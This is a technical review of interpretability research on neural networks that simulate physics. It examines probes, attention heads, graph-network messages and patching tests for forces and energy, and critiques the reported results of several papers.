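Vafa and colleagues also applied a simpler version of the probe to networks trained on Othello and on movements along a short line. This version gives two scores, each from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. The first measures whether the fine-tuned copies make the same prediction for different inputs that lead to the same state, and the second whether they make different predictions for inputs that lead to different states. The team also tested untrained networks in these experiments, and on a line with five positions, training raised the transformer's same-state score from 0.27 to 0.48 but lowered its different-state score from 0.74 to 0.68.

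The orbit experiment has no untrained network for comparison, so it's hard to say how much of the poor result reflects what the transformer learned about orbits and how much comes from fine-tuning a very large network on 100 examples. The number of examples does matter. In Othello, increasing it from 10 to 500 lowered the transformer's same-state score from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its different-state score from 0.36 to 0.85.

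The paper also claims that models with better probe scores do better when fine-tuned on new tasks. It combines the two scores into a ratio (the same-state score divided by 1 minus the different-state score) and reports absolute correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on three new Othello tasks. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio were less accurate. One untrained network with an extreme ratio of about 23 strongly affects this result, so the problem may lie more with the ratio than with the probe, but the correlations don't support the paper's claim.

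### What binning does to a linear probe

Liu and colleagues suspected that the bins were the problem. A transformer represents each token by a vector, called its embedding, which starts out random. Before training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are therefore no more similar than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

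They took the transformer that Vafa's team had released and fitted a linear probe from the 7,000 embeddings to the positions of the bins. The R² was about 0.86 for both x and y. With positions spread evenly over 100 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When they mapped a circular orbit this way, the result was four fuzzy clusters. They argue that a network with such a poor map of positions can't compute r accurately, let alone 1/r².

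They then trained small transformers on sine waves, as a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits, and measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V. The results fit the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Doubling the training data multiplies 1 − R² by 2^(−1.15), or 0.45, and doubling the number of bins multiplies it by 2^(1.33), or 2.5. With 10,000 training tokens, the formula gives an R² of 0.99 for 128 bins and 0.87 for 1,024. More bins lower R² because the network needs enough examples of each bin to learn where it belongs. Because the exponent for V is larger than the one for D, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

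The formula doesn't explain the 0.86, though. For 7,000 bins and the 20 billion tokens used to train the orbit model, it predicts a 1 − R² of about one ten-millionth, but the measured value is 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that improvement slows markedly at large D when there are 7,000 bins, so the formula evidently fails at that scale. Part of the shortfall may come from bins near the edge of the range, which few planets reach. R² is also inflated for the smallest vocabularies, because the embeddings in the sweep had 32 numbers, and a linear fit with 32 free weights to 64 random points would explain about half the variance by chance.

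A poor linear map also doesn't mean that the network lacks information about position. The token identifies the bin exactly, and the model could hardly predict orbits so well without using it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show how misleading a linear probe can be. They scrambled the state of an exact simulator of a pole balanced on a cart, using a nonlinear but reversible function. A linear probe did poorly even though the dynamics were perfect, while a nonlinear probe recovered the state completely. Liu and colleagues accept that the orbit model may store its map nonlinearly, but reply that better settings can produce a good linear map. This shows that a linear map can form, but not that predicting orbits requires one. Their probe also covers only the embeddings, and later layers could still put the bins in order.

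### Plain numbers and noisy contexts

The most direct way to avoid the problem is to give the network coordinates as plain numbers, so it doesn't have to learn a map. For this experiment, Liu and colleagues made a simpler data set with one planet per sequence. They fixed the star's pull at GM = 1, where M is the star's mass, and varied the semi-major axis from 0.5 to 2 and the eccentricity (how elongated the ellipse is, with 0 being a circle) from 0 to 0.8. Each sequence has 100 positions, 0.2 time units apart.

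Using plain numbers brought back a problem seen in other learned simulators, where small errors build up during a rollout. Here they grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second change addresses this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, much as Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues did for particles. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best.

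Plain numbers beat bins at every training set size when the noise level and number of bins were the best for that size. Without noise, plain numbers sometimes lost to bins when data were plentiful. That probably explains why Vafa's team, who had a lot of data, found that bins worked better.

These two changes improved the predictions but didn't produce a force-based network. That also required shortening the context, which is the number of past positions the network can use.

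### One orbit, two methods

A planet orbits a star at (0, 0), with GM = 1, semi-major axis a = 1 and eccentricity 0.5. The planet is at its farthest point from the star, (1.5, 0). One step (0.2 time units) earlier, it was at (1.4911, −0.1152).

A force-based model needs only these two positions. The planet's acceleration is 1/1.5² = 0.4444 towards the star. Without any force, the planet would repeat its last movement and arrive at (1.5089, 0.1152). Gravity moves it 0.4444 × 0.2² = 0.0178 towards the star, so the prediction is (1.4911, 0.1152).

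An ellipse-fitting model uses the whole history to estimate the shape of the orbit: a = 1, the semi-minor axis b = 0.866, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the star towards the planet's closest approach and has a length equal to the eccentricity when GM = 1. Here this vector is (−0.5, 0). The model then has to work out how far along the ellipse the planet travels in one step. Kepler's equation gives that as an angle ε, measured at the centre of the ellipse from the farthest point:

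ε + 0.5 sin ε = 0.2, so ε = 0.1335

The next position is (0.5 + cos ε, 0.866 sin ε), which is again (1.4911, 0.1152).

The two predictions agree to four decimals, so accuracy on this step can't show which method a network uses. But the quantities inside the two models differ. The force changes at every step, while a, b and the vector stay the same for the whole orbit.

### What the probes find in long and short contexts

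Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes for the ellipse parameters and for force at many points inside the networks and reported the best score for each. With a context of 100 positions, the probes recovered the ellipse parameters with an R² of about 0.998, but force with only about 0.9. With a context of 2 positions, force rose to about 0.999 and the ellipse parameters fell to about 0.9. The scores changed gradually between these two context lengths.

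The networks with long contexts also predicted better. That makes sense, because a network can average out noise by estimating a constant from many positions. With noise of 0.1 on each coordinate, a velocity calculated from two positions 0.2 time units apart is off by about 0.7 in each direction, while a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at a speed of only 1.

The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 is real, but it shows only whether the ellipse parameters or the forces are easier for the probes to read off. Since the star's pull is the same in every sequence, two exact positions one step apart normally determine the whole orbit, and so both sets of quantities. Force is a fixed function of the current position, which the network receives as input. The paper doesn't report scores for an untrained network with the same context, so it's unclear how much of the 0.999 comes from training.

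The force-based network can't be working exactly as in the example above either. On the tightest orbit in the data (a = 0.5, eccentricity 0.8), the planet comes within 0.1 of the star, where its acceleration is 100. A single step like the one in the example would move it by 100 × 0.2² = 4 units, on an orbit only 1 unit long. To predict such orbits, the network must do something more, such as splitting the step into smaller ones or using a different formula. The long time steps in the spring data raised the same problem.

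### A law not found, or a law hidden

The design of the original experiment probably made a force law hard to find. In a week, gravity bends Earth's path by about 0.0145 AU, roughly the width of one bin, and Saturn's by about a hundredth of a bin. A network can't measure a force that small from a few recent tokens, so it has to use a long stretch of history, and with that much history it does better to estimate an ellipse. With six-month intervals, Saturn's path bends by seven or eight bins, which is easy to detect, but Earth goes halfway round the sun in a single step.

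The training data also did not favor Newton's laws over Kepler's. Every planet follows a perfect ellipse, so Kepler's laws describe the data completely. A transformer that fitted ellipses would have a compact and correct description of the data, and could reasonably be said to understand it without having learned gravity.

But the original transformer doesn't seem to have learned even an accurate ellipse and the planet's place on it in a reusable form. If it had, 1 per cent of the scaled forces should have been enough for it to learn to predict forces that point at the sun. Its failure fits both the idea that binning left it with a poor map and the view of Vafa's team that it relies on piecemeal rules. Running the inductive bias probe on a network trained with plain numbers would help to distinguish between these explanations. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, so there is no evidence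 yet that their force-based network would pass the test that the original model failed.

Limiting the context to 2 positions also wouldn't work on the original data, where the mass of the star varies tenfold between sequences. Two positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity but not the mass of its star, so the network would need at least three to predict the next step. The researchers describe the short context as a simple, general assumption, but they chose 2 because Newton's law is a second-order equation, in which the current and previous positions determine the next. Someone facing an unknown law wouldn't know which number to choose. Still, a context of 2 is a much weaker hint than building Newton's laws of motion into the network, which is how an earlier graph network recovered the law of gravity.

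The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* describes the result as "a much more faithful internal representation of physics". The study includes no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the representation is faithful in the sense of predicting what happens when someone changes the network's internal state. The worked orbit suggests an intervention that could test this. If a researcher doubles the force stored in the network's activations, a network that uses the force as described should move its prediction from (1.4911, 0.1152) to (1.4733, 0.1152). The same edit should have little effect on an ellipse-fitting network, even though force is also readable there at an R² of about 0.9.

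In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider left the state perfectly readable, with an R² of 1, but added noise to the rule that moves it forward. The probes didn't detect the problem, while control of the cart and pole got worse. They propose a check that doesn't depend on choosing the right quantity in advance. Encoding a state and then applying the network's prediction step should give the same result as letting the real system move and then encoding its new state. All the trained networks they studied fell short of this standard, including some that controlled the cart and pole or similar simple systems well.

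Changing the data might be more informative than any of these tests. If the planets were heavy enough to pull noticeably on one another, their paths would no longer be exact ellipses, and a network that fitted ellipses would make errors that a force-based one could avoid. Computing the force would then be useful even if nobody chose the context length with Newton's equation in mind.

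## How networks represent collisions and forces between particles

A network can predict the motion of a planet on a fixed ellipse without computing a force. Forces are harder to avoid when particles collide, because at every step the network has to determine which particles are touching and how hard they push each other apart. Researchers have looked for this computation in two ways. A recent study trained a fairly ordinary transformer and searched it for parts that respond to collisions. Older work restricted graph networks so that forces would be easy to find inside them. The older work has given more precise results, partly because the designers built more of the expected structure into the networks.

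### Attention heads that pick out collisions

In *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2025) simulated 64 identical discs falling and settling in a two-dimensional box. Each disc has a mass and diameter of 1. Overlapping discs repel each other like a damped spring with a stiffness of 1,000. Ignoring damping, an overlap of 0.01 gives each disc an acceleration of 10, about the same as that due to gravity.

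The network is a transformer with four blocks of eight attention heads, in which each token represents a disc. In every head, attention scores determine how much information each disc takes from each of the others. The scores for a disc add up to at most 1, so it can also take no information from the others. The network outputs only the acceleration caused by collisions. Ordinary arithmetic then adds gravity and moves the discs forward by 0.005 time units. In rollouts of 1,000 steps, the total energy falls much as it does in the true simulation.

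To find collision-detecting heads, the researchers measured how much of each head's attention goes to discs within a small radius. Five training runs produced 160 heads. One large group scored about 0.95 and another scored close to 0. Smaller groups scored between 0.3 and 0.8 and detect collisions only in certain circumstances. One of these seems to work only once the discs have settled. No collision heads formed in the first block. Even the best ones behave oddly for some discs, often those near the top of the pile, and the researchers can't explain why.

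The score measures closeness, which isn't quite the same as collision. A head that selects touching discs would be useful, because only touching discs exert force on each other. But the size of that force depends on how deeply the discs overlap and how fast they approach each other, and a high attention score doesn't show where the network computes the force.

Hitchcock and colleagues don't remove or alter any of the heads, so it's unknown how much the predictions depend on them. Removing them would be a clean test because gravity acts outside the network. If the network detects contact only through these heads, disabling them should leave free fall intact and let the discs sink into one another. The heads would have to be disabled together, since every run produced at least seven and the others might compensate for losing one.

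Transformers trained on other tasks have developed comparable heads. *DiScoFormer* (2025) describes a network that estimates the density of a cloud of points. Of the eight heads in its first layer, three attend to points at close and middle range, one to distant points and four to points in particular directions. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) reports that attention between atoms falls roughly as 1/r² in the early layers, and compares this to the electrostatic force. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the number of atoms at distance r tends to grow as r² in three dimensions, so spreading attention evenly over all distances would produce the same pattern.

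### When the heads form

Hitchcock and colleagues also used a measure of *degeneracy* to study how the heads develop during training. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error, and the loss landscape is the error at every possible setting of those weights. A low point in this landscape is degenerate if the weights can move away from it in some direction while the error hardly rises.

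The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures this degeneracy. The volume of nearby weight settings whose error is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If a network has two weights and an error of w₁² + w₂², these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the error is only w₁², they fill a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 0.5. A lower coefficient therefore means more degeneracy. To estimate it for one head, the researchers fix all the other weights, vary the head's own weights randomly around their current values, and record how much the average error rises.

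They compared this coefficient with the correlation between a head's attention scores and the distances between discs. As collision heads develop, this correlation usually shrinks as a power of the number of training steps t. It can shrink even as a head improves, because a head that attends only to touching discs treats all longer distances alike, so its scores have little linear relationship with distance.

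One head went through two phases. From about step 4,400 to step 12,000, it detected collisions only near the floor, and its correlation fell as t^(−0.32). From about step 15,000, it detected them almost everywhere, and the correlation fell as t^(−0.08). The coefficient levelled off briefly during the first phase and then rose to a higher plateau, so the head became less degenerate as it became more general. The coefficient also levelled off in other heads while the correlation followed a power law, though the power law was visible well before the plateau.

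The shape of a minimum affects how quickly training approaches it. Near a bowl-shaped minimum such as w², the weights approach the bottom exponentially fast. Near a flatter, degenerate minimum such as w⁴, the slope shrinks faster, so the weights approach more slowly, following a power law. Hitchcock and colleagues suggest that degenerate minima govern how collision heads form. If so, structures that form early in training will be much better developed than later ones, and fine-tuning will change the early structures little.

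The evidence for power laws is thin, however. The researchers chose by eye which stretches of training to fit. None covers even a fivefold increase in training steps, and the shortest covers only an 18 per cent increase, over which an exponential curve might fit about as well. They publish coefficients for only about 20 heads, because no single set of estimation settings worked for all heads. In favour of power laws, only six collision heads lack the expected pattern, and no other heads show it. The fits also suggest that heads nearer the input usually settle first. In the second block, 7 of the 10 fitted stretches begin before step 6,200, while in the last block all 18 begin after step 15,000.

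### Messages that carry forces

The work on graph networks began from their resemblance to Newtonian mechanics. A graph network sums the messages a particle receives from other particles and passes the total to a node function, which makes the prediction. In mechanics, other particles exert forces on a particle, and the sum of these forces divided by its mass gives its acceleration. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the messages are forces, following a first version of the work in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019).

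Each network was trained to predict the accelerations of four or eight simulated particles, using one of four ways of handling the messages. The table covers springs, electric charges and two kinds of gravity (1/r and 1/r²), each in two and three dimensions. R² here measures how well the true forces account for the message components that vary most.

| Version | Form of the message | R² | Force laws recovered |
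|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 numbers | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 2 or 3 numbers, as many as the force has | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| L₁ | 100 numbers, with a penalty on their total size | 0.98 to 1.00, but below 0.01 for charges | 6 of 8 |
| KL | 100 noisy numbers, with a penalty on the information they carry | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 of 8 |

The first three versions predicted about equally well. On springs in two dimensions, for example, their errors were 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045. Whether a network's messages look like forces is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts.

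The near-zero scores in the standard version don't show that the force is missing from the messages. Cranmer and colleagues predict the message from the force, as the reverse probes in the spring study do. A message of 100 numbers can contain the force along with much that the node function doesn't use, and this test would then give a low score. An ordinary linear probe for the force might have succeeded, but the paper doesn't report one.

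### Why the message is a mixture of force components

Even in the bottleneck version, a message needn't equal the force. Suppose two neighbours pull on a particle with forces (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the net force is (3, 1). The network could send (x + y, x − y) in place of each force (x, y). The messages would then be (2, 2) and (2, 0), which add up to (4, 2). The node function can recover the net force (3, 1) by taking half the sum and half the difference of these two numbers. This works for any forces, so you can't tell from the predictions which encoding the network uses.

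The network couldn't send the cube of each force component, because it adds the messages before the node function receives them. Forces of (2, 0) and (1, 1) would become messages of (8, 0) and (1, 1), which sum to (9, 1). Taking cube roots then gives (2.08, 1) instead of the net force, (3, 1). The network can only use an encoding that lets the node function recover the net force from the summed messages.

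The general argument is short. Let φ be the node function, e₁ and e₂ two messages, and f₁ and f₂ the corresponding forces, leaving mass aside. If the network is right whenever there is one neighbour, φ(e₁) = f₁ and φ(e₂) = f₂. If it is also right when there are two,

φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

A continuous function with this property is linear. If messages and forces have the same number of components, φ can also be inverted, so every message is a linear transformation of the force, which can only rotate, stretch or mix the force's components. *SymTorch* (2026), a paper on software that replaces parts of networks with formulas, repeats this derivation.

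The argument assumes that the network predicts correctly for any number of neighbours. When the number is always the same, a message can also contain a constant, which the node function subtracts. The transformation may also depend on the receiving particle. In the gravity experiments, the best formulas for the messages contain the sender's mass but not the receiver's mass, which doesn't affect the receiver's acceleration. Those messages therefore represent force divided by the receiver's mass, rather than force itself.

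For springs in two dimensions, one number in the message of the L₁ version was approximately

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy give the sender's position relative to the receiver. The true force is 2(1 − 1/r) times (Δx, Δy). For a sender at (3, 4), the distance is 5, the force is (4.8, 6.4) and the formula gives 5.78. That is almost exactly 0.30 times the first force component plus 0.68 times the second. Another training run could produce a different mixture.

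### From a message to a formula

Cranmer and colleagues found such formulas by symbolic regression, in which a program generates formulas of increasing complexity. The researchers then choose the one with the largest proportional drop in error for its added complexity. For 1/r² gravity in two dimensions, replacing −184Δy/r² with −142m₂Δy/r³, where m₂ is the sender's mass, cut the error from 914 to 160. Longer formulas added the missing Δx and reduced the error to 18.

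The search returned a meaningless equation when run directly on the data for six bodies, without a network. The network helps by splitting the problem into separate searches for the message function and the node function. If each function has a billion candidates, searching separately means considering two billion formulas instead of 10¹⁸ combinations.

The method succeeded in 18 of the 32 cases in the table, but this count isn't entirely reliable. The paper lists the KL version on three-dimensional springs as a success, yet elsewhere gives a formula for the same case, 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, as an example of failure. The researchers used two different search programs for these results.

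They also applied the method to a problem without a known answer, predicting how dense the universe is around a clump of dark matter from the clumps nearby. The L₁ penalty left only one of the 100 message numbers active, and the resulting formula had an error of 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. They also trained the network without the densest fifth of the clumps. On those clumps, the network's error was 0.142, but the extracted formula's error was only 0.089.

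That result is useful for cosmology, but it is evidence that the formula doesn't faithfully describe the network, because a faithful description would have made the same mistakes. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the data, which moved it further from the network it came from.

### The solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) extended the method from simulated particles to observational data in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They built Newton's second and third laws into the network. It computes one force for each pair, applies it in opposite directions to the two bodies, and divides the total force on each body by a single learned number that serves as its mass.

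This design removes the ambiguity in the two-dimensional example. A fixed division replaces the learned node function, so the network cannot undo a mixture of components, and the message has to be the force itself. Only the units are still arbitrary, and the researchers fixed them by setting the Sun's number to 1.

Symbolic regression tested more than 100 million formulas and selected Newton's law of gravity. The learned masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When the researchers replaced the neural force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly pull on anything else, such as Venus, which has no moons. This is unavoidable because a body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on others.

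The network learned how the force depends on distance and mass, but the assumptions that forces act between pairs and that acceleration is force divided by mass were built in. Lemos and colleagues say they needed these assumptions, and that choices such as logarithmic distances helped. The transformers trained on planetary orbits had far less help of this kind, so the different outcomes don't show that graph networks are better at discovering physics.

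### Finding structure and building it in

Restricting a network also makes it easier to show that the network uses a quantity. In these graph networks, the node function receives information about other particles only through messages, so if a short message is a transformed force, the prediction must depend on that force. In the collision transformer, information passes through many heads in several blocks, so a head's attention pattern can look meaningful even when the head contributes little to the prediction.

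A restricted network may work differently from an ordinary one, so the clear results for the bottleneck version don't show what the standard version does with its 100 numbers. The approach is also better suited to problems that break down into simple interactions. The weather model *GraphCast* is a graph network too, but there is no known force between pairs of points to compare its messages with. Some newer work applies the method to equations for continuous materials, where neighbouring cells interact. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses an L₁ penalty and recovers a standard rule for updating each cell. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) limits messages to one or two numbers.

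Learned interatomic potentials are networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. *Latent space design of interatomic potentials* (2026) argues for building their internal quantities from quantum physics. *When Do Tensor Product Paths Matter?* (2026) instead removes parts of existing networks called NequIP models, which combine information about the directions of neighbouring atoms along many separate paths. Symmetry can make a path useless. For example, two identical neighbours on opposite sides of an atom contribute opposite vectors, which add up to zero. This cancellation is exact only in the first layer, but disabling 60 per cent of the paths changed the error in the forces by only 0.04 to 1.83 per cent. The models can therefore do without those paths on these data, but the result does not show what the remaining paths compute.

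*Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) tests how well the activations of one potential can reconstruct those of another. It finds that fine-tuned models keep a strong imprint of their original training. This fits Hitchcock and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning changes little, but the paper doesn't examine individual structures such as collision heads.

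Little or no published work seems to use activation patching or sparse autoencoders on particle simulators or interatomic potentials. The closest example may be *PairSAE* (2026), which trains sparse autoencoders on a protein-structure model's representations of pairs of components. Patching would suit the disc simulator well. A researcher could take two states that differ only in whether one pair of discs touches, and copy the collision heads' activity from the touching state into the other. For an overlap of 0.01 between slow-moving discs, the heads' output should push the pair apart with an acceleration of about 10.

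## Whether a model uses the energy that a probe can read from it

A designer can build a graph network so that its predictions have to depend on forces. Energy is a harder case. The total energy of a frictionless pendulum is a conserved quantity, meaning a function of the state that stays constant as the system moves. Liao and Cao argue that networks trained to predict the next state encode energy in a form that a linear probe can read, but don't use it. If so, finding energy inside a learned simulator doesn't show that the simulator relies on it, and isn't a reason to trust the simulator more. Liao and Cao are probably right that such networks don't need energy. But their experiments support this much less than they appear to, largely because their main measure could come out near zero whether or not a network used energy.

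### Why a simulator can do without energy

Take the undamped spring from the earlier example, with a natural frequency of 1 and a time step of 0.1. If its mass is 1, its energy is E = ½(x² + v²), and the exact next state is

x′ = 0.995x + 0.0998v, v′ = −0.0998x + 0.995v

A weight at (1, 0) has an energy of 0.5. Its next state is (0.995, −0.0998), and its energy is still 0.5. The energy stays constant because the four coefficients describe a rotation, which preserves x² + v². A network that had learned these coefficients would conserve energy throughout a rollout without computing it. Computing the energy wouldn't help the network predict the next state either, since x and v already determine it.

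A network could still use energy, though. It might store E together with the phase p, which is how far the spring is through its cycle, and compute

x′ = √(2E) cos(p + 0.1), v′ = −√(2E) sin(p + 0.1)

With E = 0.5 and p = 0, this again gives (0.995, −0.0998). The two networks make identical predictions, so we can distinguish them only by experimenting on their internals.

The argument that energy is unnecessary is most convincing for short steps, such as the 0.02 time units that Liao and Cao use. Computing the energy would be more useful for a network that had to predict many swings ahead in a single step, because the energy determines how widely the pendulum swings and therefore its period.

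### The interchange test

The test has three stages. The researchers fit a linear probe for the conserved quantity φ and scale its weights to get a direction û of length 1. They then take a target state s and a donor state s′, with activations h(s) and h(s′), and replace the target's component along û with the donor's, as in the cart example. Finally, they run the rest of the network on the patched activation, h_new, and record a single number g from the output. Over many pairs of states, the *transfer correlation* is

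τ = corr(Δg, Δφ)

where Δg is the change in g caused by the patch and Δφ = φ(s′) − φ(s). If τ is close to 1, the output rises and falls with the donor's energy. If τ is close to 0, it doesn't. The researchers also report the slope, meaning how much g changes for each unit of φ.

The two controls, a probe refitted to shuffled values of φ and a random direction, help show whether a patch merely disturbs the output in a general way, but not whether the measure misses real effects.

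Each system has two versions of g. The first is a coordinate of the network's own prediction of the next state. The second is the output of a head, a small additional network that the researchers train to calculate φ or a closely related quantity from the original network's frozen activations.

### The pendulum and the other systems

The main example is a small feed-forward network that receives a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω and predicts both one step later. The pendulum's energy is ½ω² − g₀ cos θ, where g₀ is the strength of gravity. A linear probe recovers the energy from the network with an R² of 1.00, but patching the energy direction has almost no systematic effect on the predicted next state (slope 0.0000, τ = −0.01).

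The head predicts the pendulum's turning point, the widest angle it reaches. The pendulum stops there for a moment, so its energy alone determines this angle. When g is the head's output, the same patch gives τ = +0.97 and a slope 25 times as large as for a random direction.

| System | Conserved quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
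| Pendulum, recurrent network | energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.70 |
| Electrical circuit | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Particle attracted to a centre | angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Wave | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Kepler orbit | energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |

The pattern is very regular, and Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity it represents. They anticipate the objection that this is trivial, and reply that when only the objective changes, the network starts using the same direction in the same activations, which it did not use before.

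The effect sizes are less stable than they appear in the table. In a separate statistical check, which the paper calls conservative, both effects stay clearly above zero, but the pendulum's falls from +0.97 to +0.17 (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.28) and the particle's from +1.00 to +0.73.

### What the head measures

The reply about a changed objective depends on the head, and the head's response is close to guaranteed. Suppose the head is linear and learns the same weights w as the probe, which is likely if both are trained to recover energy from the same activations. Since w points along û, patching changes the head's output by

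w · h_new − w · h(s) = w · h(s′) − w · h(s)

The right-hand side is the probe's reading for the donor minus its reading for the target. If the probe is accurate, this equals Δφ and τ must be 1. The later layers of the original network don't appear in the calculation, so we can't learn anything from the result about how the simulator works. *PhysSAE* (2026) makes a related point about networks with a linear last layer, where any change to the final activation passes directly to the output.

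A nonlinear head could calculate the energy in other ways, such as from position and velocity, and largely ignore the direction that the probe found. That may be why the electrical circuit scores only +0.31 even though its energy is readable at 0.99. So the score measures how far a newly trained head happens to read energy in the same way as the probe.

Changing the head also replaces the part of the network being studied. A fairer test of the training objective would be to train two complete simulators, one to predict the next state and the other on a task that needs energy at an intermediate stage but not as the output, such as predicting a pendulum's position many swings ahead.

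Liao and Cao seem to have trained separate networks in some cases, which explains why they report two very different R² values for wave energy. The table gives 0.99, which is for a network trained to output energy, but elsewhere the paper gives only 0.13 for the network trained on the next state. A linear probe can hardly read energy from the next-state network, so the wave is not an example of a quantity that is readable but unused.

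The drop to 0.13 still shows that the objective can strongly affect what a probe finds. It also casts doubt on the pendulum's perfect score. A pendulum's state has only two numbers, and a probe can usually combine a handful of nonlinear neurons to approximate any smooth function of two numbers, even before the network is trained. The wave's energy is a sum of squares over dozens of values, which is much harder to get by accident. The researchers don't report a probe on an untrained network, so the R² of 1.00 may be weak evidence of what the pendulum network learned.

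### Why the next-state score could be zero anyway

The near-zero scores have a different problem, because a network can use energy and still score near zero. In the spring network that stores E and p, which does use energy, patching in an energy of 2 in place of 0.5 doubles the amplitude. If the weight was to the right of its rest position, the predicted position moves from 0.995 to 1.99, a change of +0.995. If it was the same distance to the left, the prediction moves from −0.995 to −1.99, a change of −0.995. Δφ is +1.5 in both cases, so over many pairs the opposite changes cancel and τ is zero, even though the network can't predict anything without energy.

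The cause is a symmetry. Reversing the signs of x and v gives a mirror-image state with the same energy, but every coordinate of the prediction changes sign. If the data contain both kinds of state equally often, and the network treats them as mirror images, no coordinate of its prediction can correlate linearly with a change in energy. Every system in the table has such a symmetry. For the particle and the orbit, it is a half-turn around the centre, which leaves both energy and angular momentum unchanged. The head isn't affected, because its output is the same for both states. So switching g from a coordinate to the turning point could by itself raise τ from about 0 to nearly 1.

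None of this shows that the networks use energy, but Liao and Cao go too far when they write that patching energy changes the prediction no more than patching a random direction. A slope or a correlation measures only whether the change varies with φ, not how large the change is. It would be simple to repeat the experiment with g set to the energy of the predicted next state. Then τ would be 1 for the network that stores E and p, and 0 for a network that multiplies the state by four fixed coefficients and happens to have an unused energy direction.

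Even with a better choice of g, it is hard to say what the right answer should be. A weight at x = 1 with v = 0 has an energy of 0.5, and raising that to 2 requires changing x or v. One could double x, or keep x = 1 and raise v to √3. The patch is not designed to do either, and it may leave the activation encoding the position and velocity of one state and the energy of another, which no real spring can have. A network might ignore such an edit because the rest of the activation outweighs it.

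### The rule about algebra

Liao and Cao propose a rule for predicting when the next-state score will be zero. They call a conserved quantity *entangled* with the output if it is approximately a weighted sum of the output coordinates plus a constant, in which case patching it automatically moves the prediction. They call it *separated* if it depends on the outputs nonlinearly, with no linear part over the range of the data, in which case patching it has no effect.

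For two masses joined by a spring, the total momentum P = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ is entangled, because the network has to output both velocities. An effect on the prediction can't show whether the network uses P or just v₁ and v₂, so the researchers rightly set such cases aside as confounded. The rule fits the pendulum, the circuit and the wave, where energy is separated and scored about zero. It doesn't fit the Kepler orbit, whose energy the paper classes as entangled although it scored only −0.02. The cases that fit also have a simpler explanation. A quantity with no linear part doesn't correlate with the outputs, and τ is a correlation, so the rule may describe the measure better than it describes the networks. The mirror-image argument also predicts the division between momentum and energy, since momentum changes sign in the mirror image and energy doesn't.

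The main experiment for this rule also contains the second oddity, a reported correlation of τ = −1.02 for the spring's momentum. No correlation can be below −1. The appendix repeats −1.02 in a table, but its text gives −0.69 for the same case. The −1.02 may be a regression slope entered in the wrong column, since a slope can be below −1.

The researchers then trained a head to output asinh(P), a nonlinear function that always increases with P, and τ became +0.60. Because this head outputs a function of P instead of predicting the next state, its output has to depend on P. The researchers call this the cleanest control in the paper because they say it changes only the algebra of the output. Their main table gives a τ of +1.00 for a readout based on momentum itself, without the asinh. If that figure is right, the sign changes even when the output is linear, so the nonlinearity can't be the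 cause.

### Redundant copies

Patching can also miss a quantity that the network stores more than once. Suppose an activation holds (E, E²), and the later layers calculate the energy as the square root of the second number. The probe for E uses the first number and scores R² = 1. Patching the first number from a donor with E = 2 into a target with E = 1 changes the activation from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The later layers still calculate an energy of 1, so energy looks unused although the output depends on it.

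Liao and Cao have direct evidence of this problem. They trained pendulum networks of different widths on an energy-related target, so all of them had to use energy in some form. As the width increased from 16 to 32 to 64 neurons, the probe's R² stayed at 0.98, but τ fell from +0.70 to +0.37 to +0.19. They attribute the decline to redundancy and conclude that their high scores underestimate how much the networks use energy. By the same reasoning, a score near zero doesn't show that a network doesn't use energy. They also patched 5 and 16 directions at once in the next-state pendulum network, and the slopes remained as small as for random directions. This is some evidence against redundancy, though opposite effects would also cancel in those slopes.

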